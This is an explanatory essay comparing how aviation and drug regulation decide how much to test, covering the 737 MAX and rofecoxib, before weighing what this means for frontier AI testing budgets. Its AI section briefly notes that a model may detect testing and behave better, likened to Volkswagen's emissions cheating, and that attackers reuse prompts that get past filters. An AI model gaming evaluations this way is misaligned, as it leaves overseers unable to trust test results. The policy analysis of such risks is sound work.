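In many modern airliners, computers move the elevators, the surfaces on the tail that pitch the nose up or down. Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment, in which they work out what would happen if the computers stopped moving the elevators or moved them in a way nobody had commanded. If the elevators suddenly pushed the nose down just after takeoff, the aircraft would probably crash, so they class this failure as catastrophic.

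That classification determines most of the later work. Because no single failure is allowed to cause the crash, the design needs something like a second computer that monitors the first and can disconnect it. Suppose the first computer gives a dangerous command once in a million hours. To keep the crash rate to one in a billion hours, the chance that the monitor is already broken when this happens can be at most 1 in 1,000. If the monitor breaks once in 100,000 hours without anyone noticing, mechanics have to check it at least every 100 hours, since 100 ÷ 100,000 = 1 ÷ 1,000. The FAA prefers that the aircraft detect the fault itself, so the manufacturer has to show that this isn't practical before relying on mechanics' checks.

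The elevator software is Level A, so the team writes tests for every requirement, measures how much of the code the tests run, and has other people check the results. Engineers then connect the real computers to a test rig and deliberately cause faults, such as cutting the power to one computer or freezing a sensor's reading. Pilots fly the worst cases in a simulator, and test flights confirm the results for the cases that are safe to try in the air. The cost of testing the elevators is the total cost of these tasks.

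By contrast, the manufacturer of an in-flight entertainment system has to show that the system can't start a fire, give anyone a shock or interfere with other systems, but doesn't have to prove that it will play films.

### Flight hours and costs

Aviation also has some fixed minimums. Section 21.35 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires at least 300 hours of test flying for an aircraft with a new type of turbine engine. For other aircraft the minimum is 150 hours, according to a training document by ARSA (2025), a trade association for aircraft repair companies. The UK CAA's *21.A.35 Flight Tests* sets the same minimums. These flights have to give "reasonable assurance" that the aircraft is reliable and works properly. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 33.87*, the manufacturer must also test the engine separately, generally by running a six-hour sequence 25 times. Before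 an airline can use a new type of aircraft, the Code's *§ 121.163 Aircraft proving tests* requires another 100 hours of flying.

Manufacturers of large airliners fly far more than the minimum because they have to show compliance with so many rules. Airbus flew five A350-900 test aircraft for about 2,600 hours in under 16 months before European regulators certified the type in September 2014. By the rule of three, 2,600 hours without a particular failure would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 870 hours. The flights show how the aircraft handles, whether its systems work together and whether the engineers' predictions were right, but they are too few to establish that catastrophic failures are as rare as one in a billion flight hours.

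Cost figures are much less reliable than flight hours. People in the industry often estimate that verification, which includes reviews and analysis as well as tests, accounts for at least half the cost of developing the most critical aircraft software. This rule of thumb comes partly from companies that sell verification tools, and manufacturers rarely publish the accounts needed to check it.

The share can also change a lot while the standard stays the same. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) compared two similar aerospace projects, one that followed the traditional sequence of design, coding and testing and one that worked in short cycles. The second took 76 percent less effort per requirement and still met the Level A objectives. However, Umer lists increased verification effort as a drawback of the short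 cycles, because the team repeated checks in each one. Verification therefore probably took a larger share of a much smaller total. The comparison covers only two projects, and Umer was evaluating his own method, but it illustrates why a percentage would be a poor measure of how well a manufacturer had tested its software.

### Why testing can't show one in a billion

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli make the classic argument against proving such low failure rates by testing. They consider a system that may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that limit, it would fail on average once every 10 billion hours. Testers would expect to wait 1.14 million years for a failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

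Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, examine several ways around this. One is to track how quickly a program improves as programmers fix its bugs, then extrapolate. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs to 0.08 percent as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing.

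Another option is to test faster than real time, which can work for a system that rarely has to act. If a system receives one input a month and testers can try an input in a tenth of a second, the expected test takes only 16 days. But a flight control system handles ten or more inputs per second, so there is little idle time between inputs to skip.

A third approach is to have three teams write the same program separately, then use the output that at least two of the versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, tested on a million inputs, failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Rare joint failures are also hard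 to measure. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

Other researchers have reached similar but less absolute conclusions. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, argues that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be scientifically justified. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, shows that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, but thinks measuring it is unlikely to be practical in every case.

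Butler and Finelli conclude that regulators must either make the requirement much less demanding or give up on measuring whether software meets it. In practice, aviation regulators have given up on measuring this. The FAA acknowledges that testing complex systems exhaustively may be impossible or impractical, and lets manufacturers rely on a disciplined development process instead.

### What aviation relies on instead

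*Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind DO-178C. In many places, neither the standard nor its supporting document explains why software that meets the objectives should be considered acceptable. Holloway and Graydon could fill these gaps only by stating that the objectives were sufficient. Meeting the 71 objectives for Level A doesn't demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion, though some tables, including Rapita's, print that figure beside Level A. The main evidence for the DO-178C process is the safety record of aircraft whose software was developed under it.

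Redundancy covers some of what the process misses. Designers have to assume that any single component will fail during a flight, however reliable it is, and show that the aircraft can survive. This works well only when parts fail independently, so the FAA tells manufacturers to look for single causes that could disable both a main system and its backup, such as shared power supplies, sensors that feed several systems, and mistakes in shared requirements.

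Service history is the third source of confidence. The world's airliners fly tens of millions of hours a year, far more than any test program could. If a new system closely resembles one with a good record, the manufacturer may need much less analysis, provided it identifies the differences and explains why the old record still applies. A system unlike any before it has no service record to draw on until it is already carrying passengers.

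All of this depends on classifying hazards correctly. Holloway and Graydon point out that DO-178C relies on a separate safety process to identify hazards and on correct requirements for the whole system. Software can meet all its requirements and still be dangerous if those requirements are wrong.

### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, a sensor gave a falsely high reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Software called MCAS, which Boeing had designed to push the nose down when that angle was too high, then did so repeatedly.

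Boeing had classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as a major failure because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and correct the problem. The rules allow a major failure to happen as often as once in 100,000 flight hours and to result from a single fault, so Boeing could let MCAS depend on one sensor. The rules would have prohibited that design if Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic.

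MCAS also became more hazardous during development. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the stabilizer, the large horizontal surface on the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Boeing kept the lower classification despite these changes.

Boeing tested its assumption about pilots in the wrong conditions. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests had moved the stabilizer without reproducing the sensor fault that could cause the movement. The test pilots therefore didn't face the stall warning and the conflicting speed and altitude readings that the crews faced in the accidents. A congressional investigation found that in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic.

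More test flights probably wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the sensors rarely failed. A simulator session with one false sensor reading and all the resulting alarms could have exposed it at very little cost. Boeing could have run that session without a larger testing budget if it had correctly judged which failure mattered.

The FAA might have caught the mistake, but it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees authorized to act on its behalf. They knew the aircraft well, but Boeing paid them and they worked under its deadlines. Key FAA certification engineers later told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they hadn't known about the more powerful version of MCAS.

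After the first crash, service history did show the danger. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash happened three months after the estimate.

### What changed afterwards

Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two angle-of-attack sensors and stay off if they disagree. The software now acts only once each time the angle gets too high, and pilots can always overpower it with the control column. The FAA allowed the aircraft to return to service in November 2020, after 20 months on the ground.

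The next month, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it inside manufacturers. It can't delegate approval of a critical system's design until it checks the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can act without a pilot's command.

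In 2024 guidance that implements part of the law, the FAA asks manufacturers to document more clearly how systems can fail and how quickly pilots will react. Manufacturers should verify that the crew will notice a warning and can reasonably be expected to respond in time. They should also consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all, and may need tests or simulations to confirm a hazard's classification. The FAA warns that several failures that seem minor or major on their own can be catastrophic together. The guidance accompanies a revision of section 25.1309 that draws on working-group recommendations from 2010, so some of these ideas predate the crashes.

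The new guidance leaves in place the kind of judgment that Boeing got wrong. The FAA still considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of a pilot's mistake. A manufacturer may still assume that the pilots will respond correctly if the warnings are recognizable and the required actions don't overload the crew.

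## How drug development decides how much to test

Engineers can often calculate how an aircraft part will behave before they build it. Drug developers know much less in advance, because they can't tell from a molecule's structure how it will affect thousands of patients with different bodies and illnesses. Regulators therefore rely mainly on trials in people, and the size of a trial depends on what it has to show.

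### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company first tests a compound in cells and animals to see whether it might work and what dose is poisonous. Before giving it to people in the United States, the company must send the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), along with manufacturing details and a plan for the first trial. The FDA has 30 days to review them and can block the trial if, for example, it would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk. An ethics committee called an institutional review board also checks that the trial's benefits outweigh its risks, according to the American Kidney Fund's *Phases of clinical trials*.

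The trial sizes and lengths below come from the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research. The last column comes from the US Congressional Budget Office's report *Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry*.

| Stage | Main question | Participants | Length | Drugs that get this far, of 100 entering phase 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | What dose can people tolerate? | 20 to 100 | Several months | 100 |
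| Phase 2 | Does the drug seem to work, and at what dose? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 60 |
| Phase 3 | Does it benefit patients, and what are its side effects? | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Just over 20 |
| Phase 4, after approval | What did the earlier trials miss? | Several thousand | Varies | About 12 win approval |

After each phase, the company decides whether to pay for the next one. The average cost rises from $28 million in phase 1 to $65 million in phase 2 and $282 million in phase 3, so dropping a weak drug early saves a lot of money. Companies can ask the FDA for advice on designing phase 3. They don't have to follow it, but the FDA later decides whether the results justify approval. It can also require a phase 4 trial to look for side effects that appear only in wider use. The Congressional Budget Office cites an estimate that the average drug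 takes about ten and a half years from the start of preclinical work to approval.

### How many patients a trial needs

Most phase 3 trials compare patients who take the drug with patients who take a placebo or an existing treatment. The two groups will differ somewhat by chance, even if the drug does nothing. Statisticians therefore choose the smallest benefit worth detecting and estimate how much results vary between patients. They also decide how often they will tolerate a false positive, in which a useless drug looks effective, and a false negative, in which the trial misses a real benefit. For a measurement such as blood pressure, the number of patients in each group is roughly:

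n = 2 × σ² × (a + b)² ÷ δ²

Here δ is the benefit and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients' results vary. The numbers a and b come from the bell curve and grow as the tolerated error rates shrink. A false-positive rate of 2.5 percent gives a = 1.96, and a false-negative rate of 10 percent gives b = 1.28.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company wants to detect a 5-point drop in blood pressure, and that the standard deviation is 15 points. Each group then needs 2 × 225 × 10.5 ÷ 25, or about 190 patients, for a total of 380. If the company expects 15 percent of them to quit, it has to enroll about 450.

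| Change to the example | Patients per group |
|---|---|
| None | 190 |
| Detect a 2.5-point drop | 760 |
| Standard deviation of 20 points | 340 |
| False-negative rate of 20 percent | 140 |
| False-positive rate of 0.5 percent | 270 |

Halving the benefit that a trial must detect quadruples the trial's required size, while cutting the allowed false-positive rate to a fifth increases it by only about 40 percent. A drug with a small benefit therefore needs a large trial even if the regulator's standard of proof stays the same. Cancer trials have also had to become larger or longer because patients now live longer with better treatments, so researchers need more patients or more time to observe enough deaths to compare the groups.

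### One trial or two

The FDA long expected two successful trials before approving most drugs, though it made many exceptions, especially for cancer. In February 2026, Prasad and Makary announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one trial would normally be enough if other evidence supported it. At the time, Makary headed the FDA and Prasad ran its center for vaccines and other biological products.

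They acknowledge that a second trial greatly reduces false positives. If a company tests a useless drug, the chance of a favorable result is 250 in 10,000 with one trial and about 6 in 10,000 with two. But they argue that scientists now understand much better how drugs work, so evidence from biology can replace some of the statistical evidence. They also cite the expense of pivotal trials, the kind that approval depends on, which cost $30 million to $150 million each.

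The value of the second trial depends heavily on how many of the drugs in trials actually work. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, 100 of them work, and a trial detects a working drug 90 percent of the time. With one trial each, about 90 working drugs and 22 useless ones pass, so a fifth of the successes are false. With two trials each, 81 working drugs pass and probably no useless ones. But if 500 of the 1,000 drugs work, less than 3 percent of the successes are false even with one trial.

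The FDA's revised draft guidance of June 2026 takes this into account. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the draft warns that the usual 2.5 percent threshold may be too lenient if, before the trial, the drug seemed unlikely to work. The FDA may accept a weaker result when other evidence strongly supports the drug, such as successful trials of similar drugs.

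These calculations assume that the two trials go wrong independently. Prasad and Makary point out that even four trials can mislead if a company compares its drug with an outdated treatment. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former FDA officials criticized how the agency developed and announced the policy. BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* raises the concern that, for conditions as common as diabetes, one large trial may not reveal all of a drug's benefits and risks. A second trial of the same size would double the number of patients in whom side effects could appear.

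### How many patients it takes to find side effects

Companies have a good reason to make trials large enough to prove that a drug works, because a trial that is too small will probably fail to do so. They have less reason to look hard for harm, because a small trial is also less likely to find a side effect. Regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States therefore agreed on standard numbers of patients. The European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995) sets out their guideline, ICH E1, which covers drugs taken for more than six months for non-life-threatening conditions. The agency's *ICH E1 Population exposure* page still lists it as the current version.

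Under the guideline, about 1,500 people in total should have taken the drug, including those who took it only briefly. Usually 300 to 600 patients should have taken it for six months, and at least 100 for a year. The table applies the rule of three and also gives the chance that at least one patient would have a rarer side effect.

| Patients who took the drug | Rate ruled out if nobody has the side effect | Chance of at least one case if it affects 1 in 1,000 | Chance if it affects 1 in 10,000 |
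|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 in total | 1 in 500 | 78% | 14% |
| 600 for six months | 1 in 200 | 45% | 6% |
| 300 for six months | 1 in 100 | 26% | 3% |
| 100 for a year | 1 in 33 | 10% | 1% |

Regulators expect trials to measure side effects that about 1 percent of patients have within three months, but not those that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000. They also require trials to treat some patients for longer, because a few side effects appear late or get worse with time. The guideline calls the number of patients to follow for a year "to a large extent a judgement", based on both statistics and practicality.

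Finding one case of an illness also doesn't prove that the drug caused it. If the illness almost never occurs in people who don't take the drug, two or three cases may be enough to alarm doctors. But heart attacks are common even without the drug, so researchers need a comparison group to tell whether patients are having more of them than usual.

The standard numbers change with the drug. Companies need more patients if animal studies or similar drugs suggest a delayed danger, if the benefit is small, or if most people taking the drug are healthy and won't benefit. They may need fewer if the disease is rare. When the regulators wrote the guideline, Japan accepted as few as 500 patients because it required companies to monitor drugs after approval.

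### What the trials of rofecoxib missed

The FDA approved rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, in May 1999. About 5,000 people had taken it in trials, more than three times the guideline's total, and those trials hadn't shown an increased risk of heart attacks or strokes.

The first strong warning came from VIGOR, a trial Merck ran to show that rofecoxib was gentler on the stomach than naproxen, an older painkiller. About 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took one drug or the other. By 2000 the results showed 20 heart attacks among patients taking rofecoxib and 4 among those taking naproxen. The trial had no placebo group, so Merck could argue that naproxen had protected patients' hearts. In 2002 the FDA had Merck add the findings to rofecoxib's label, but the drug stayed on sale.

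APPROVe, a trial of whether rofecoxib could prevent growths in the colon, settled the question. It compared the drug with a placebo in about 2,600 patients. For every 100 patients treated for a year, there were 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events with rofecoxib and 0.78 with the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after more than five years on sale.

A version of the sample-size formula for event rates shows why the earlier trials could miss this difference. Researchers would need to follow about 3,400 patients in each group for a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. APPROVe came close, with the equivalent of about 3,100 patients on rofecoxib and 3,300 on the placebo for a year. Among the guideline's 100 patients treated for a year, researchers would expect 1.5 events with rofecoxib and 0.8 without it, a difference too small to distinguish from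 chance.

Doctors' reports of suspected side effects were also unlikely to show whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks. Many people with arthritis are old enough to have heart attacks anyway, so doctors had little reason to blame a painkiller. But so many people took rofecoxib that even a small increase in risk harmed a large number of them. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

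Testing after approval was also part of the problem. A placebo-controlled trial designed to measure heart risk could have begun after VIGOR's warning, four years before the withdrawal. It would have needed thousands of patients, a tiny fraction of the number already taking the drug.

### What share of the cost goes to trials

DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016), in *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*, surveyed ten companies about 106 drugs. They estimated that companies spend $1.4 billion for each drug that wins approval, including spending on drugs that fail. About $965 million of that goes to trials. The Congressional Budget Office gives figures of $1,065 million for trials and $474 million for preclinical work, which appear to be the same estimates in 2019 dollars.

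*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) starts from the prices in actual trial contracts and gets lower totals. In the table, capital costs are the returns a company could have earned by investing its money elsewhere while waiting for approval.

| Study | Costs included | Share that goes to phases 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
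| DiMasi and colleagues | Spending, including failed drugs | 69% |
| DiMasi and colleagues | The same, plus capital costs | 57% |
| Sertkaya and colleagues | Spending on one successful drug | 68% |
| Sertkaya and colleagues | Spending, including failed drugs | 60.5% |
| Sertkaya and colleagues | The same, plus capital costs | 53% |

The two studies are less independent than they appear in the table. Companies rarely publish what they spend on preclinical work, so Sertkaya and colleagues estimated it using the ratio of preclinical to trial costs that DiMasi and colleagues had found. The shares from Sertkaya and colleagues are lower mainly because their totals also include the FDA's review and phase 4 trials. Without those two items, the 60.5 percent share rises to 69 percent and the 53 percent share to 57 percent.

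The share also varies by disease. Phases 1 to 3 account for 41 percent of spending on a successful drug for stomach and bowel conditions, and 86 percent for a drug for pain or anesthesia. Total costs vary even more. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues, 2025) puts the median at $708 million and the average at $1.31 billion. The average is higher because a few drugs are extremely expensive to develop.

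These percentages don't measure safety spending alone. The same patients who show whether a drug lowers blood pressure also show whether it damages the liver, and nobody can sensibly divide the cost of treating them between the two questions. The share spent on trials also excludes some safety work, such as testing for poisonous doses in animals. Companies spend as much on trials as they need to answer the FDA's questions, and the FDA doesn't require any particular percentage.

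### Who pays for the review

Since 1992, companies have also paid fees toward the FDA's review of their drugs. The fee for an application with clinical data is $4,600,753 in fiscal year 2027, according to *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* from RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. That is about 0.65 percent of Mulcahy and colleagues' median cost of developing a drug. The FDA expects the fees to bring in about $1.5 billion before adjustments for inflation and other factors.

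Application fees are meant to provide only 20 percent of the FDA's revenue from drug fees, according to a notice in the Federal Register. The rest comes from annual fees on drugs that companies already sell, which makes the FDA's income steadier because the number of applications changes from year to year. The company pays for its trials separately and usually hires the people who run them. The fees pay for FDA staff, whom the company doesn't choose, to examine the results.

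Critics worry that depending on these fees will make the FDA too accommodating to the companies that pay them. Congress has to renew the program every five years, and the FDA negotiates its goals for review times with the industry beforehand. The current authority expires in September 2027, according to FDA's *PDUFA VIII*. But without the fees, the FDA would need much more public money or have to manage with fewer reviewers, and slower reviews also harm patients.

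### The cost of waiting

Long trials delay good drugs as well as bad ones. Critics of the FDA have long argued that it is too cautious because the public blames it for approving a harmful drug but rarely notices the people who die waiting for a useful one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new drug has a 90 percent chance of saving 2,000 lives a year and a 10 percent chance of having a fatal side effect that would kill 5,000 people before anyone noticed. Testing it for two more years would prevent 500 deaths on average by catching the side effect, but the delay would cause 3,600 deaths on average. For a painkiller like rofecoxib, waiting would have been much less harmful because most patients could take older drugs that relieved pain about as well.

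Companies can sometimes save time without testing fewer people. The developers of the first COVID-19 vaccines overlapped trial phases and built factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked. The Congressional Budget Office reports that three vaccines had emergency authorization about a year after the first US case. The trials for the first two had roughly 44,000 and 30,000 participants. This speed was expensive, and the US government provided more than $19 billion to seven manufacturers, partly to cover the risk that their vaccines would fail.

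Another way to save time is to approve a drug on early evidence and require the company to complete the proof later. Under accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced in 1992 for serious illnesses, a company can rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumor shrinkage that is reasonably likely to predict whether patients will live longer or feel better. *가속승인* (이, 2026), a South Korean guide for investors, explains that the company then has to run a confirmatory trial and that the FDA can withdraw approval if the trial fails. In September 2026 the FDA used this route for iberdomide, in combination with other drugs, for patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer (The Cancer Letter, *FDA grants accelerated approval to iberdomide combination for MM*, 2026).

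Early approval can greatly benefit patients. Prasad and Makary give the example of imatinib, a leukemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 because it improved patients' blood counts. Deaths from the disease later fell sharply as more patients took it.

Duties that apply after approval can also take years to protect patients. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. Its confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023 while the company contested its removal. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs with accelerated approval and let it require a confirmatory trial to be under way before granting that approval.

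Many drugs reach patients on surrogate evidence without these duties. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a study of adult cancer drugs that the FDA approved over the past two decades. Most of the approvals were regular ones that extended a drug to new uses based on surrogate endpoints. A regular approval doesn't automatically require a confirmatory trial, so doctors may never learn whether the drug helps those patients live longer.

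## Where aviation and drug testing fit AI poorly

Some people calling for stricter AI testing want to model it on aviation or medicine. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls cars, airplanes and drugs the best analogy for AI at its current stage. The economy depends on them, but they can kill large numbers of people if companies design or operate them badly. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, said on a podcast in October 2026 that convincing the FDA takes about a billion dollars of work, and that AI should face at least that kind of requirement. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes both remarks.

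To justify a large testing budget, the comparison needs a full argument:

1. Airliners and approved drugs are acceptably safe.
2. The amount of testing they get is a main reason for this.
3. Frontier AI models resemble them in the ways that matter for testing.
4. Therefore, AI developers should test on a similar scale.

### Did testing make aircraft and drugs safe?

Almost everyone agrees that airliners are acceptably safe. Acceptable risk is harder to judge for drugs, because regulators accept side effects when the benefits outweigh them. The patient who takes the risk also gets the benefit. But a hospital that loses its records in an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model, so developers can't apply the FDA's standard of acceptable risk unchanged.

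Some critics think the FDA demands too much testing. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the example of propranolol, a heart drug. The FDA first approved it in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. According to estimates the article cites, delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. If those estimates are right, the FDA's standard may be too strict even for drugs.

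It is also hard to say how much of aviation's safety comes from testing. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that flying became dramatically safer as governments tightened the rules, but engines, radar and pilot training improved over the same decades, and many of the new rules had little to do with testing aircraft. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites the 1956 Grand Canyon crash as one of the accidents that led to much stricter standards. That crash was a midair collision between two airliners, and more testing of either one would not have prevented it. Aviation also puts great effort into learning from each failure, as *Beyond Training* (2026) notes.

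Testing deserves more of the credit for safety in drugs than in aviation. In 1937 a US company sold the drug sulfanilamide in a poisonous liquid without testing the mixture for toxicity, and it killed over 100 people. The US then made approval before sale mandatory. A cheap animal test would have revealed the danger, so this case is a better argument for requiring basic tests than for requiring expensive ones. Today most drugs that enter trials are never approved, which keeps many useless or harmful ones off the market.

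Even if testing is the main cause, "a similar scale" could mean several things. The table applies four figures from these industries to the earlier hypothetical model, whose training run cost $500 million. The second and third rows count training as the only development cost besides testing.

| Figure borrowed | Testing budget for the model |
|---|---|
| Hinton's cost of convincing the FDA | $1 billion |
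| Trials at 60.5 percent of drug spending, including failed drugs | $766 million |
| Verification at half the cost of the most critical aircraft software | $500 million |
| Average cost of phases 1 to 3 for one drug | $375 million |

These budgets are 16 to 42 times the hypothetical $24 million round of tests. But much of a drug trial's cost goes to recruiting, treating and monitoring patients, which most AI tests don't involve, so a developer that spent as much would have no reason to think its evidence was as good.

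### Differences in the product

Developers replace models within months. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with models that "come and go in just 10-15 months". Castro (2026) adds in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that the FAA takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. Both comparisons exaggerate the problem. The drug figure includes years of research before any trial. Trials are slow partly because patients take months to respond, whereas AI testers can run thousands of attempts at once.

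A model's short life is still a reason to spend less on testing each release. If a drug stays on sale for 12 years (an assumed figure), $375 million of trials costs $2.6 million per month of sales. A $24 million round of testing for a model that lasts a year costs $2 million per month, close to the figure for the drug. Developers should also favor tests they can reuse on the next model.

A drug company seeks approval for particular conditions, but customers can use a model for almost anything. Carpenter and Ezell warned in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that regulators would struggle even to define the product. The same model can behave very differently once a developer adds a filter or connects it to new tools. No budget could cover every use, so AI testing should focus on a short list of severe harms. Amodei's list is cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that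 could accelerate the other three. Developers also need some open-ended testing because, as *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out, models can gain abilities that nobody planned.

People also attack AI models. If one prompt in 10,000 gets past a filter, an ordinary customer will rarely send it, but an attacker who finds it can reuse it and post it online. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a safety certificate for AI based on aviation's methods, but it leaves out attacks because those methods treat failures as random. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* observes that drug development isn't built to deal with people who would use a drug against others. Attackers are a reason for a larger budget, much of it for skilled people and automated searches that try to defeat the safeguards.

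An AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave better, which an aircraft can't do. Volkswagen deliberately created a similar problem by programming diesel cars to reduce their emissions during official tests. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Repeating the official test would have given the same misleading result. AI developers likewise need more realistic tests, which may not require a larger compute budget.

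Every copy of a model has the same flaws. Drug companies need many patients partly because people's bodies differ, while an AI developer can test one copy and learn about all of them. That saves compute, but any flaw the testers miss will be in every copy. A second copy is a poor backup because it is likely to make the same mistakes as the first. Stix and colleagues consider aviation accidents too localized to be the best comparison. They think AI has more in common with dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, which can cause harm that spreads quickly and is difficult to undo. Shared flaws therefore justify a larger testing budget when the possible harm is severe.

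The FAA could ground the 737 MAX and Merck could withdraw rofecoxib, but developers can't recall published model weights. Before publishing weights, a developer has to do the kind of testing that a drug company could leave until phase 4, after approval, so it needs to reserve more compute for testing before release.

### Differences in the rules and the cost

Aviation has its one-in-a-billion limit, but Levy and Perl find that no major set of AI rules defines acceptable risk in numbers. They suggest that a public authority set the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs it covers, and that testers then measure whether a system complies. They demonstrated this on an automatic braking system, which performs a single task. Language models are harder to certify because whether they refuse a request depends heavily on how it is worded.

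The budget can't be calculated until someone chooses a failure rate. The earlier round cost from $24 million to $3 billion, depending on how rare a failure it had to rule out.

AI developers usually don't need a regulator's approval to release a model. A drug company pays for trials because it can't sell the drug otherwise, while an AI developer can cut its tests short and release the model anyway. But in June 2026 OpenAI restricted a new model's release at the US government's request, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Anthropic also took its Fable model offline for weeks after the government imposed export controls on it. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, complains that outsiders don't know what made these models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough.

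The official process has a similar flaw. Under a June 2026 executive order, the government asks developers for up to 30 days of access to models whose hacking abilities exceed a classified threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. A developer that doesn't know the threshold can't work out how much testing would show that its model falls below it. The lack of a regular approval process is therefore a reason to set the testing budget differently, through a published plan that outsiders can hold the company to.

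Finally, AI tests compete with research and sales for the same chips, whereas enrolling patients in a drug trial doesn't slow the company's chemists or factories. If the displaced work is worth twice the price of the compute, a $24 million round of testing costs the developer $48 million. This is a reason for a smaller testing budget than another industry would need for the same evidence.

### The dispute over an "FDA for AI"

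In May 2026, Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wrote that Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, had said the administration was studying an order that would require advanced AI to be "proven safe" before release, as the FDA requires of drugs. The White House soon softened this position. By late September it had settled on self-regulation with independent audits, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

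Developers disagree about how much power the testers should have. Amodei wants qualified outsiders to test every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, and he wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release. He thinks transparency was enough while the risks were unclear, but that the risks are now serious enough for binding rules. OpenAI also supports mandatory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, but the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal couldn't block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

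Castro argues that models are information products, closer to publishing than to pharmaceuticals, and that the United States has long rejected government approval of speech. He also expects political favoritism. Londoño shares this worry but thinks the government's informal vetting may be worse than an FDA, which at least has to decide on technical grounds and follow an established process. Amodei wants safeguards against favoritism too. These are strong objections to giving officials broad power over releases, but much weaker objections to a company testing its own model thoroughly.

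Castro's point about foreign competition matters more for the budget. If attackers can already download an equally capable model from abroad, testing a US model for the same ability will prevent less harm. Testers should therefore compare a new model with what is already available. This comparison gives little reason to test less if the new model is well ahead of its rivals.

Congress may still create a formal approval process. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before each release. Another, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside companies, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, and some models released today would have been replaced by then.

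### What AI developers can borrow

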